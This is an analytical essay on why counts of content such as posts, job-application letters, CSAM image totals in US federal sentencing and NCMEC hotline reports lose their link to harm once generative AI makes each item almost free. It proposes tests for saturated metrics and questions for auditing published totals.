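# Measuring harm when generated content costs almost nothing to produce

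## What a count of content measures and what near-free generation changes

Courts, internet platforms and child-protection hotlines often measure harm by counting items, such as the images on a hard drive, the posts removed in a quarter or the reports received in a year. These counts are easy to collect and compare, and when each item took time or money to make, a larger count was usually a fair sign of more harm. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, weakens that link because it can produce another item for a fraction of a cent.

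Suppose a group posts 1,000 misleading messages a month about a vaccine, then buys access to a language model and posts 100,000 the next month. Output has risen a hundredfold, but it is unclear whether anyone is worse off. The count is equally consistent with a hundred times as many people believing something false and with the same readers seeing the same number of messages as before, while most of the messages go unread.

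A harm metric is any number used as a proxy for how much harm an activity does, such as dollars lost, people defrauded or posts removed. A count-based measure is a harm metric that rises with the number of items someone produces, holds, sends or reports. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more item, excluding startup costs.

### The parts of a harm total

The harm that a body of content does to the people who see it is a product of four quantities:

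H = N × r × q × s

N is the number of items, r is the number of people each item reaches, q is the chance that a person it reaches comes to harm, and s is how severe that harm is, in dollars or on some other scale. (An image can also injure the person it depicts, whether or not a stranger ever sees it. For that kind of harm the person depicted has to count among the people reached.)

Real items differ, so r, q and s have to be averages, and the average that matters is that of the whole product r × q × s. Averaging each factor separately can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose one post reaches 1,000 people and harms none of them, while another reaches 10 people and harms one in ten. Together they harm one person. Multiplying the number of posts (two) by their average reach (505) and their average chance of harm (5%) gives about 50.

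When the average of r × q × s stays constant, H grows by the same factor as N, and the count is a good harm metric. When the average changes, the count does not reflect the change. Suppose a fixed audience views 1,000 items 500 times each, for a total of 500,000 views. If 100,000 items compete for the same audience and draw 5 views each, the total is still 500,000. If each view goes to a different person and has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, 500 people are harmed in both cases. N rose a hundredfold, but r fell to a hundredth of its earlier value, so H did not change.

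Any past stability in the average harm per item would have come mostly from marginal cost. Someone who pays a writer for every post has a reason not to commission posts that nobody will read, so the items that exist tend to be ones that somebody expected to work. Once an extra item costs almost nothing, it makes sense to produce items with a tiny expected audience on the chance that a few catch on. Bulk e-mail worked this way long before language models. The added items will then tend to do less harm apiece than the older ones, so the average falls as the count rises.

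It could also rise, because the same software that makes items cheap can fit each one to its reader, which might raise q, and can write fluently in languages that the sender speaks badly. Cheap generation alone therefore doesn't show whether the count overstates or understates harm. Finding out requires measuring the other three factors, which few people have done so far. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies or surveys on narrow topics, many of them about whether people could tell machine-made content from human work.

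### Quantity as a sign of effort

Counts were once useful for a second reason that has little to do with audiences. Each item took effort, so a large number of items was evidence of commitment, resources or intent. A man who wrote 400 letters to a stranger showed something about his state of mind, whatever the letters contained. A group that covered a city in posters had money, volunteers or both. A rule that sets longer prison sentences for larger collections of images makes more sense if a large collection took years to gather.

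Economists call this a costly signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. An observer can learn something about a person from an action if it costs some people less than others, so that only some find it worthwhile. If the action becomes cheap for everyone, the observer learns nothing from it.

Nobody seems to have measured this breakdown directly for harmful content, but Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured it carefully for job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*. They used the internal records of Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short remote jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief cover letter. Their sample holds about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. That period includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the site's introduction in April 2023 of a button that drafts the cover letter, which was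 given to some paying members.

They measured the effort behind each letter as the time from a worker's first click on the job post to the submission of the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. For the signal, they had a language model grade each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job. A letter that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

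Before language models, application letters worked as a signal in the way Spence's theory requires. A given worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and workers who had put in more effort were more likely to finish the job well once hired. Employers favored better letters. Among the applications they seem to have looked at, a letter one standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

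By spring 2024 that figure was about $15. The estimates imply a steeper drop per point on the scale, from roughly $9 to roughly $3, because scores had spread out and a standard deviation now covered more points. Among letters drafted with the site's own tool, the link between effort and score had reversed, and letters that took longer tended to score lower. Letters written without the tool still scored higher when workers spent longer on them, but employers could not see which letters had been drafted with it. A high-scoring letter also no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

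Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal affects hiring by simulating the earlier market without the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes the signal is lost completely, which had not happened in the real market in 2024.

The study is only indirect evidence about counts of posts or images, because employers read cover letters rather than count them. The inference from a finished text to the time spent on it still applies. When each tailored letter took a minute and a half, a thousand of them took about 25 hours of someone's attention. A thousand letters generated with a button take very little, and a reader cannot tell them from the earlier ones.

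Anyone with a photocopier or a script could already inflate a count, but copies are easy to spot. An analyst can collapse ten thousand identical messages into one before counting, much as Galdin and Silbert did with recycled letters. Generated items can all differ, so the count of distinct items, which used to be robust, is now easy to inflate as well.

### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People often cite Goodhart's law, named for the British economist Charles Goodhart, when a number stops tracking the thing it stood for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, quotes Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

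David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The proxy may match the goal imperfectly, so that selecting strongly on the proxy also selects for the mismatch (*Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone). The relation between proxy and goal may hold in the ordinary range but fail at extremes. The two may be correlated without either causing the other, so that changing one doesn't change the other. Finally, other people may game the proxy.

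All four begin with someone trying to influence the measure, but a count of content can fail even when nobody is. The group that goes from 1,000 posts to 100,000 wants readers, and has probably never seen the platform's table of removals. The job market is a better example, because applicants had always tried to influence the employer's judgement and their incentive to do so didn't change. Their letters remained a useful signal for years because a better letter took time to write, and the signal weakened when that time was no longer needed.

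The two failures need different remedies. An institution can counter gaming by keeping its metric secret, changing it often, or punishing the people who game it. None of these helps when a count no longer tracks harm because items cost almost nothing to produce. The only remedy then is to measure something else. Both failures can occur together. If a platform pays its managers by the number of posts removed, they can easily raise that number once there are millions of worthless posts to remove.

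### Which costs fell and which did not

Generating content is one cost among several. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propagandist would save by switching from paid writers to a language model. Its prices are now out of date, but the structure of the calculation has held up well.

Musser put the expected cost of a human-written post at about 44 cents, using news reports and job advertisements about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post of 40 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) cost $0.0024 to generate on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musser used a range from $0.0006, to allow for cheaper models, to $0.024, to allow for operators who run their own machines.

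Most operators, Musser thought, would still have a person check each draft. The model then beats hand-writing when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

where w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster that person can review a draft than write one, IC the cost of generating a draft, and p the share of drafts good enough to use. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a hand-written post costs about 36 cents. Reviewing a draft costs 6 cents and generating it costs 1 cent, and if three drafts in four are usable, a finished post comes to about 9 cents. Averaging over 10,000 random draws from the ranges, Musser found that a model became worthwhile once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. At three-quarters usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, though the 95% interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The inputs were thin: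 a handful of press reports for the wages, and studies of programmers for the speed of review.

Prices have dropped a long way since. OpenAI now charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, one of its cheapest models, which brings Musser's 40-token post to $0.00002, a 120th of the GPT-4 figure. Ten million posts would cost $200. On GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, they would cost $16,000. These sums cover only the text of the posts. Prompts cost extra, and so does any reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI tells its business customers that more reasoning effort can mean more tokens. Even so, costs are clearly falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In an example from Roodman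 and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, scoring 75% on a science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

The new prices barely change the results of Musser's formula, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. If generation were free, the cost of a post would fall from 9 cents to 8, and the saving on 10 million posts would grow by about $130,000, from a base of $2.7 million. Musser had already noticed that none of the results depended much on the price of the model. Without a reviewer, the text of 10 million posts would cost between $200 and $16,000, depending on the model, instead of about $800,000. In 2023 Musser expected only campaigns meant to distract to skip review, because the quality of a single post hardly matters in them. Models have become much more reliable since, and the case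 for checking every post has weakened with each release.

The formula leaves out other costs. Posting requires accounts, and Musser observed that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content. Operators also have to keep the accounts from being detected and find channels where real people will see the material. Cheap text doesn't remove these costs, so some counts still indicate effort. For example, the number of established accounts a group controls is a better measure of its resources than the number of posts it publishes.

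Post counts were a poor measure of harm even before ChatGPT existed. From the files that Twitter released on state-linked accounts, Musser estimated about 17 million posts for Saudi Arabia and 7 million for Egypt by the end of 2021. Many of these posts were automated quotations from the Quran. Anyone who ranked countries by volume would have put Saudi Arabia well above Russia, which had 5 million posts, and learned little about which country had done more damage.

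### Four relations between volume and harm

Lai and colleagues describe the link between how much content someone produces and how many people it reaches as "complex and nonlinear". That is right, but too general to help someone judge a particular figure. Four simple relations cover most cases.

Harm may grow in proportion to the number of items. If each forged invoice goes to a different company, for example, and the same share of companies pay, twice as many invoices cause twice the losses. In such cases, a count is as good as any other measure of harm.

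Harm may level off when the same people see item after item and each person can suffer the injury only once. A reader who already believes a rumour cannot be convinced of it again, so there are fewer and fewer people left for later items to affect.

The audience may limit harm, as in the example of the 500,000 views. When it does, extra items mostly displace other items of the same kind. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com. After ChatGPT's release, applications per job rose from about 29 to about 63, while the number that employers appear to have considered rose from about 12 to about 17. Galdin and Silbert inferred the number considered from clicks and rankings.

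Harm may come from overload, when items arrive faster than people or institutions can process them. An extra item does no harm of this kind until capacity is reached, after which each one delays another or keeps it from being seen. The loss may fall on someone who had nothing to do with the excess content, such as a good applicant whose letter nobody opened or a caller whose true report sat in a queue behind invented ones.

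The same hundredfold rise gives very different results under the four relations. The figures below keep the 0.1% chance of harm per view.

| Relation | Conditions | At 1,000 items | At 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per item | Every item draws 500 new viewers | 500 people harmed | 50,000 people harmed |
| Levelling off | The same 1,000 people see every item; each can come to harm once | 632 people harmed | All 1,000 harmed |
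| Limited by audience | Items share 500,000 views | 500 people harmed | 500 people harmed |
| Overload | Staff can check 10,000 items in time | None left unchecked | 90,000 left unchecked |

A single flood can follow more than one of these patterns at once. The vaccine messages might leave readers no worse off, because their time was already full, and still overwhelm the moderators who must review every post a user reports. Views would then stay the same while the moderators' backlog grew each day, and an analyst who tracked only one of these measures would get the wrong answer about the other.

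## Checking whether a count still separates cases, using image counts in sentencing

A count that guides decisions has to be higher in serious cases than in mild ones. Anyone with the case records can check whether the count still differs between cases, without estimating harm. United States federal courts offer an unusually well-documented example. In cases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which US statutes still call child pornography), the recommended prison term rises with the number of images. File sharing and cheap storage made acquiring another image almost free well before generative AI did the same for making one. The court records therefore show what happens to a count-based rule when each additional image costs almost nothing.

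### How the image table works

Federal judges start with the Sentencing Guidelines, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's manual. Each crime has a base offence level. Sentencing enhancements, which are listed features that make an offence worse, raise that level. The final level and the defendant's criminal record together give a range in months. Judges must calculate and consider this range, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they may sentence above or below it.

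Section 2G2.2 of the manual covers possessing, receiving and distributing CSAM. Its paragraph (b)(7), known as the image table, raises the offence level as follows:

| Number of images | Levels added |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| 10 to 149 | 2 |
| 150 to 299 | 3 |
| 300 to 599 | 4 |
| 600 or more | 5 |

Congress wrote this table in the PROTECT Act of 2003 instead of leaving it to the Commission. The most common possession case starts at level 18. It gains 2 levels for the age of the children, 4 for especially severe content, 2 for the use of a computer and 5 for the number of images, then loses 3 because the defendant accepted responsibility. The total is 28, which gives a defendant with little or no criminal record a sentencing range of 78 to 97 months. Without the five levels for images, the range would be 46 to 57 months.

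### Most cases reached the top tier

The U.S. Sentencing Commission told Congress in 2012 that the guideline no longer separated more culpable offenders from less culpable ones, because features meant to mark the worst cases had become typical as technology changed. The Commission measured the problem again in *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021), a study of 1,340 cases from fiscal year 2019.

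The median case involved 4,265 images, about seven times the top threshold, and the largest involved nearly three million. Defendants received the full five levels in 77.2% of cases. Combining the Commission's figures for the three types of offence gives about 95% of defendants receiving at least two levels, so only about 18% of cases fell in the three middle rows of the table.

A simple measure of how well the table separates cases is how often two defendants drawn at random fall in different rows. This happens in a little under 40% of draws, and in about 60% both defendants are in the top tier. If defendants were spread evenly over the five rows, the two would fall in different rows 80% of the time.

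A measure is saturated when nearly every case exceeds its top threshold. The image table was close to saturation in 2019. The two-level enhancement for using a computer had reached it, since more than 95% of defendants received that enhancement. An enhancement that everyone receives lengthens all sentences, as a higher base level would, but doesn't help the judge distinguish between defendants. Between fiscal 2005 and 2019, the average bottom of the recommended range rose from 98 months to 136.

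### Judges stopped following the range

Average sentences rose much less, from 91 months to 103. The share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 73.3% in fiscal 2005 to 32.7% in 2011 and 30.0% in 2019. Some of the drop probably came from the 2005 Supreme Court decision, which freed judges to depart from every guideline. But the decision cannot explain all of it, because the Commission describes the within-range rate for this guideline as one of the lowest of any.

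Prosecutors also supported a sentence below the range in 22.5% of the 2019 cases, up from 13.4% in fiscal 2010. The pattern continued after the study. In fiscal 2022, 55.6% of CSAM offenders received a downward variance, meaning a lower sentence on general sentencing grounds, according to a federal judge whose opinion appears on FindLaw. The judge added that applying the guideline mechanically in such cases could create the disparities it was meant to prevent.

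The Commission also compared 119 possession cases in which the defendants had the same enhancements, the same criminal history category and the same guideline range of 78 to 97 months. Their sentences ran from probation to 228 months, with an average of 47 months, and 81.5% were below the range. The average falls inside the 46-to-57-month range that would apply without the levels added for images. This doesn't prove that judges were ignoring the image table in particular, since they may have been discounting the other enhancements too.

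The 119 people had identical scores, which does not mean they had done identical things. Part of the spread may be judges responding sensibly to facts that the guideline leaves out, and part may be differences between judges. The Commission's data suggest that the first accounts for some of it, because sentences moved with three factors that it had proposed in 2012 as a better basis for sentencing:

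- content, meaning what the collection contains and how the person gathered and kept it;
- community, meaning involvement with other offenders, especially in online groups;
- conduct, meaning sexual abuse or exploitation in addition to the CSAM offence.

In the 2019 cases, 43.7% of offenders had taken part in an online community and 48.0% had engaged in aggravating sexual conduct, before the offence or alongside it. Average sentences were 71 months for people with neither factor, 79 for those who had taken part in a community and 134 for those with aggravating conduct. Judges stayed within the sentencing range in 44.3% of cases with aggravating conduct, compared with 15.6% of cases with neither factor.

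A yes-or-no factor separates cases best when about half of them have it, so conduct separates them almost as well as any such factor could. The existing guideline captures conduct poorly, since only about 14% of offenders received its five-level enhancement for a pattern of abuse.

### What Congress and the Commission have done since

In 2012 the Commission asked Congress for express authority to rewrite the provisions that Congress had dictated. By 2021 Congress had not acted on the request, and the table still uses the 2003 thresholds.

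In December 2025 four senators from both parties introduced the *Sentencing Accountability For Exploitation Act* (2025), or SAFE Act. It would strike the image table from the manual and order the Commission to write a new guideline. The new guideline would have to account for factors similar to the Commission's three, including abuse of children, membership of dedicated groups, encouragement of other offenders, severity of the content, and methods of concealment. Quantity remains one of many items, worded as "the number of items of child sexual abuse material or the number of victims". The bill leaves the size of each enhancement to the Commission but forbids it to lower the base offence level.

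The House included a SAFE Act title in a larger bill on the online exploitation of children, the *James T. Woods Act* (2025), and passed the bill by voice vote on January 12, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version. The last action in the official record of the *James T. Woods Act* (2026) is the committee's report to the full Senate on March 2.

The Commission has not acted on the image table on its own initiative. The seven guideline amendments it adopted in April 2026, summarised by Resch (2026) in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, cover subjects such as drug offences and the rules for multiple counts, but not the image table. The *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026), the Commission's work plan for the year to May 2027, does not mention the table either. The plan does include a general evaluation of the guidelines, and it leaves room to respond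 to new legislation or to settle disagreements between appeals courts, one of which is over what counts as an image.

### The unit of the count is unstable

The table counts images and does not mention video. In its commentary, the explanatory notes printed with the guideline, the Commission treats every video as 75 images, but it has never explained where that number came from. It adds that a longer sentence may be warranted if a video runs substantially more than five minutes.

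In the Third Circuit case *United States v. Robert Haggerty* (2024), an appeal from a federal court in Pennsylvania, Haggerty challenged the rule that counts each video as 75 images. Agents had found 92 still images and 8 videos on a tablet in his truck. A second tablet, at his house, held another 5 stills and 1 video, which the official calculation overlooked. Haggerty argued that videos should not count at all or, failing that, that each should count once. The government defended the 75-image rule and argued, as a fallback, that each frame of a video is an image and that video runs at 24 frames a second. By its account, the eight videos from the truck contained 313 seconds of illegal content and the one from the house contained 311 seconds.

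| Rule | Truck tablet (92 stills, 8 videos) | Both tablets (97 stills, 9 videos) | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stills only | 92 | 97 | 2 |
| Each video is one image | 100 | 106 | 2 |
| Each video is 75 images | 692 | 772 | 5 |
| Each frame is one image | 7,604 | 15,073 | 5 |

Depending on the counting method, the tablet from Haggerty's truck held anywhere from 92 to 7,604 images. His sentencing range was 121 to 151 months with a five-level increase, and would have been 87 to 108 months with a two-level increase. The trial judge applied the rule that counts each video as 75 images, but went below the resulting range and sentenced him to 96 months, citing his age, health, remorse and lack of a criminal record.

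The appeals court held that "image" plainly means "frame" when the item is a video. It found no dictionary that treated a video as an image, and it concluded from the table's history that Congress wanted punishment to rise with the amount of material. It sent the case back for a new sentence even though Haggerty probably qualified for the same five levels. Another appeals court has since counted frames too, in *United States v. Kluge*. The *RJ May Sentencing Memorandum* (2026), a filing in a later case, quotes that decision. A majority of a Sixth Circuit panel had earlier accepted the 75-image rule.

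Counting each video frame as an image puts even more cases in the top tier. At 24 frames a second, 25 seconds of video makes 600 images, enough for that tier. The Commission could establish the contents of 1,237 collections in its 2019 sample, and 1,071 of them (87%) included at least one video. Under the frame rule, nearly all of those 1,071 would be in the top tier, whatever else they contained.

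By contrast, a federal trial court in Virginia rejected the 75-image rule in 2025, in *United States of America v. Hasson Julian Roberts*. Investigators had found 13 pictures and 127 videos, which come to 9,538 images under the rule and 140 if each video counts once. The judge added two levels instead of five, which lowered the sentencing range from 97–120 months to 70–87. Counting frames would have produced a far larger number than either total, since the longest video alone, at 11 minutes 20 seconds, has about 16,000 frames.

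Prosecutors had asked for a sentence below the original range but withdrew the request after the ruling lowered that range. The judge then imposed 40 months, which was below the new range.

The 75-image rule produces some odd results, according to the opinion. Someone with nine photographs of extreme abuse gets no increase, while someone with one video lasting less than a second gets two levels. Eight clips lasting seconds in total are enough for the full five-level increase. (The opinion gives the number as six, but six clips count as only 450 images.) The count doesn't depend on the length of a video, the nature of the abuse or the number of children.

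The Supreme Court may settle part of this. Its 1993 decision in *Stinson v. United States* told judges to follow the Commission's commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline itself. A 2019 decision about other agencies, *Kisor v. Wilkie*, allows such deference only where the text of a rule is genuinely ambiguous. The Third Circuit and the Virginia court applied the stricter test. In April the Court agreed to decide in *Beaird v. United States* whether *Stinson* still holds, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). It heard argument on October 13, and Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* described the justices as sceptical of the arguments against deference. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *Supreme Court to Reconsider Deference to Sentencing Guidelines Commentary*, expects a decision by June 2027. If *Stinson* survives, the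 75-image rule will probably return in the courts that dropped it, and judges would again use the same unit, though an arbitrary one.

### Files that the user could not open

Even a still image is a less definite unit than it seems. *When All Files Count the Same*, a 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how investigators find images on a seized device. Their software can parse the file system, the device's index of what it stores, to find files that an ordinary user could open, along with their names and dates. The software can also carve, which means searching the raw storage without the index and reconstructing any pictures it finds. Carved images include deleted files and copies that a browser saved automatically while loading a page. They usually have no name or date, and an ordinary user could not access them.

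The image table gives both kinds the same weight. But a carved image may have arrived in a pop-up, belonged to a previous owner of the computer, or been deleted by the user when they found it. It may also be left over from a collection that a skilled offender hid. The note therefore argues that judges should ask how each kind of file got there and adjust the sentence accordingly, and it proposes no fixed discount.

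Browsers save files to disk without the user deciding to keep them, so a file count used as evidence of intent can grow without any choice by the user. An investigator who reports parsed and carved files separately gives the judge some basis for assessing intent, and forensic software already records whether each file was parsed or carved.

### The case for counting

One reason to punish a larger collection of images more heavily was that it showed more effort and commitment. That reason weakened as downloading became easy, just as a polished cover letter stopped showing a worker's effort on Freelancer.com.

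The other reason is that each image of a real child is a separate injury to that child. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, told The Washington Times (2022) that offenders victimise the child again every time they view or share the image, and called this a "crime in perpetuity". In the Virginia case, at least seven of the people depicted in Roberts's collection submitted statements and claimed restitution for the continuing harm from his and others' possession of the images. They were typically adults by then. On this argument, a large collection does more damage than a small one even if it took no effort to gather, so images becoming easier to collect is no reason to stop counting them.

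The argument is good, but it doesn't show that files are the right thing to count. If the injury comes from viewing and sharing, a file shared a hundred times matters more than a hundred files nobody opened. If the injury is to people, the number of different children matters. The Commission partly accepts this in its commentary, which allows a higher sentence when the image count greatly understates the number of minors.

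Some supporters of the table have also argued that collectors sustain a market. The Harvard note cites the legal scholar Jelani Jefferson Exum, who replies that the Commission never explained how each step in the table matches a larger contribution to that market. The objection is especially strong where people copy files from one another without paying.

Courts can check a count quickly and get the same result everywhere, provided that they agree on the unit. The count also still carries some information. In the Commission's data, the median was 6,300 images for people convicted of distributing CSAM or of receiving it with intent to distribute, 4,674 for those convicted of receipt without that intent, and 2,350 for those convicted of possession. Convictions are only a rough guide to conduct, since 56.8% of the possession group had also distributed CSAM. The table treats all three medians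 the same because they are far above 600. One remedy would be to raise the thresholds and keep the count.

A rough model shows how long that might last. Collection sizes vary enormously, so it is reasonable to assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of cases above a threshold T is then

share above T = Φ( ln(m/T) / σ )

where m is the median collection, σ measures how widely collections vary, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance from the middle of the curve into a proportion. With the Commission's median of 4,265 and 77.2% of cases above 600, σ comes out at about 2.6.

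Suppose Congress moved the top threshold to 4,265, so that half of cases exceeded it. If the median collection then grew tenfold with the same spread, about 81% of cases would exceed the new threshold, which is slightly worse than in 2019. If it grew a hundredfold, 96% would. Resetting the threshold to the median each year would avoid this problem, but the same collection would then receive a shorter sentence every year as other people's collections grew. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each image is an injury.

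### Rules that put less weight on quantity

The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, moved the image count to a later stage of the sentencing decision. It consulted on the change in 2012, and the new guideline took effect in April 2014. A judge first decides what the offender did (possessed, distributed or produced images) and which of three severity categories the images fall into. Together, these set the starting point for the sentence, which for the most severe category is one year in custody for possession, three for distribution and six for production.

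Under the guideline, the court considers volume only after setting the starting point, as one of several aggravating factors that can raise the sentence. Another is whether the offender put images where many people might see them. The guideline therefore treats potential audience separately from the number of items, unlike the American table.

The guideline loses some precision by setting no figure for a high volume, so two judges may disagree about whether 5,000 images is a lot. The American experience suggests that this loss is smaller than it looks, since under a table with exact thresholds, 119 people with identical scores still faced sentences ranging from probation to 19 years.

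Counting also takes investigators' time. A 2017 review by the Queensland Sentencing Advisory Council in Australia found that police were dealing with collections of more than 100,000 files. Classifying them for court took officers away from identifying the children in the images. If an officer needed five seconds to classify each file, 100,000 files would take about 140 hours. Most of those hours don't help the judge decide the sentence when the total is already far beyond any level that would affect it.

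### What a count means for generated images

The Commission's commentary counts a "computer-generated image" as one image, just as it counts a photograph. The federal definition of child pornography that it relies on covers computer-generated images that a viewer could not distinguish from pictures of a real minor. A program that produced one such picture every five seconds would reach the 600-image threshold in 50 minutes, even if left unattended. By the next morning, the total would measure how long the program had been running, and a court could learn very little from it about the person who started it.

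Whether the image count indicates anything about injury depends on who is in the pictures. An unaltered photograph or video of a real child records abuse, and the argument that each one injures the child applies in full.

Software can also produce sexual images of an identifiable child from an innocent photograph. These images have a real victim too, but the number of files is a poor measure of the harm to that child. If an offender generates a thousand variations and they never leave his computer, the thousandth probably adds little harm, whereas a single image that circulates at the child's school may do great damage.

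A wholly generated image depicts no actual child, so a count of such images cannot measure injuries to the people depicted. These images may do harm in other ways, for example by occupying investigators who search for a child who does not exist, but those harms must be measured separately.

American law already partly separates images of real children from wholly generated ones. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, explains in *The ENFORCE Act* that prosecutors use the CSAM statutes when an image depicts a real child, even if AI has altered it, and obscenity law when the image is wholly generated. The penalties can differ significantly. The Senate has unanimously passed the ENFORCE Act, which would narrow the gap. In a statement from Senator Cornyn's office, the bill's supporters urged the House to pass it too.

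Whether an image shows a real child can decide whether possessing it is a crime. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government alleged that Anderegg had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic CSAM. The trial court dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home on First Amendment grounds, but allowed the charges of producing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. In August 2026 the appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects such possession because "no real child appears in them", as YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) reported. The judges separately urged the Supreme Court to change the law. Under the ruling, the number of wholly generated images in a private collection doesn't affect a possession case in the Seventh Circuit's territory, while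 one photograph of a real child is enough for a conviction.

A single total hides all of this. Two invented collections of 5,000 images each show how much:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images of real children | 40 | 5,000 |
| Altered images of an identifiable child | 960 | 0 |
| Wholly generated images | 4,000 | 0 |
| Real children depicted | 7 | 300 |
| Levels under the image table, if all images count | 5 | 5 |

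Collection A would receive two levels if only its unaltered images were counted. Anyone who reports a total should therefore break it down by type, with a separate row for images of unknown origin. That row may be large, because the Seventh Circuit describes generated images as virtually indistinguishable from real ones. The number of images of real children should then be reported as a range, from the number investigators have confirmed to that number plus all the images of unknown origin.

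### A test for saturation

The image table suggests a test for any count that sorts cases into tiers or triggers a decision at a threshold. The test requires two percentages, preferably for several consecutive years.

The first check is the share of cases above the top threshold, which was 77.2% for the image table in 2019. There is no natural cut-off, but once most cases are in one tier, the measure leaves most pairs of cases tied. The trend matters as much as the level, because a share that climbs every year means the thresholds are becoming outdated. It also helps to recalculate the share using another reasonable unit, such as files instead of frames. If the result changes a lot, the tiers reflect the choice of unit more than the cases.

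The second is the share of decisions that follow the measure. For the federal guideline this was 30.0%, although that figure reflects all the enhancements together, not just the image count. The share needs a baseline, such as how often the same people follow comparable measures, since decision-makers may depart from a rule simply because they find every penalty under it too harsh. If their departures correlate with some other fact about the case, as judges' sentences did with aggravating conduct, that fact may be a better measure.

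Each percentage can mislead without the other. A high share of cases in the top tier is not a problem if nearly all of them are that serious. A measure can also separate cases perfectly but have nothing to do with harm, such as the length of defendants' file names. Changing the thresholds can always fix the first percentage, but it improves the second only if the count still tracks something decision-makers have reason to care about.

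The same test would work for a platform that sends every account with more than 50 posts a day to a human reviewer. If automated posting pushes most accounts over 50, exceeding that number no longer marks an account as unusual. If reviewers start choosing cases by the number of complaints instead, that shows they have stopped relying on the post count. The test requires records of individual cases, so it doesn't work on a single published total, such as a hotline's yearly count of reports.

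## Auditing a reported total

Even without case records, a reader can find out a good deal about a published total by asking five questions in order:

1. What is one unit? A total may count reports, files, distinct files, events or people.
2. Who or what detected each unit? A victim who complains, a trained reviewer and an automatic scanner find different things and make different mistakes.
3. How many of the flags did somebody review, and what share held up? Until then a flag is only a suspicion.
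4. What is the denominator, meaning the total against which the count should be set? It could be every file scanned, every image made or everyone who uses a product.
5. Did detection change? A new law, form or scanner can raise a count while the harm stays the same.

The choice of unit alone can change a total many times over. American law requires online companies to report any CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The hotline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The companies' reports contained 61.8 million files, including 29.4 million images, fewer than half of which were distinct. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

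A change in reporting rules can affect a total just as much. Online platforms submitted 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Between those years, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. The more than twelvefold increase in reports therefore doesn't show whether trafficking itself increased.

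### The 1.5 million reports linked to AI

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Reports grew about 300-fold in two years, but they are not counts of generated images, so they don't show that the problem grew by that much.

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had received 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the Internet". The next day the paper corrected the article to say that the figure also included attempts to create such material. NCMEC called the increase alarming, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.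 Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes these events.

Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. They came from scans of data Amazon planned to use to train its AI models, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg News investigation also published as The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. Nearly all of the data came from outside sources. The scanner compared a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, with a database of known abuse images. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, so their only link to AI was that the files were in data intended for training.

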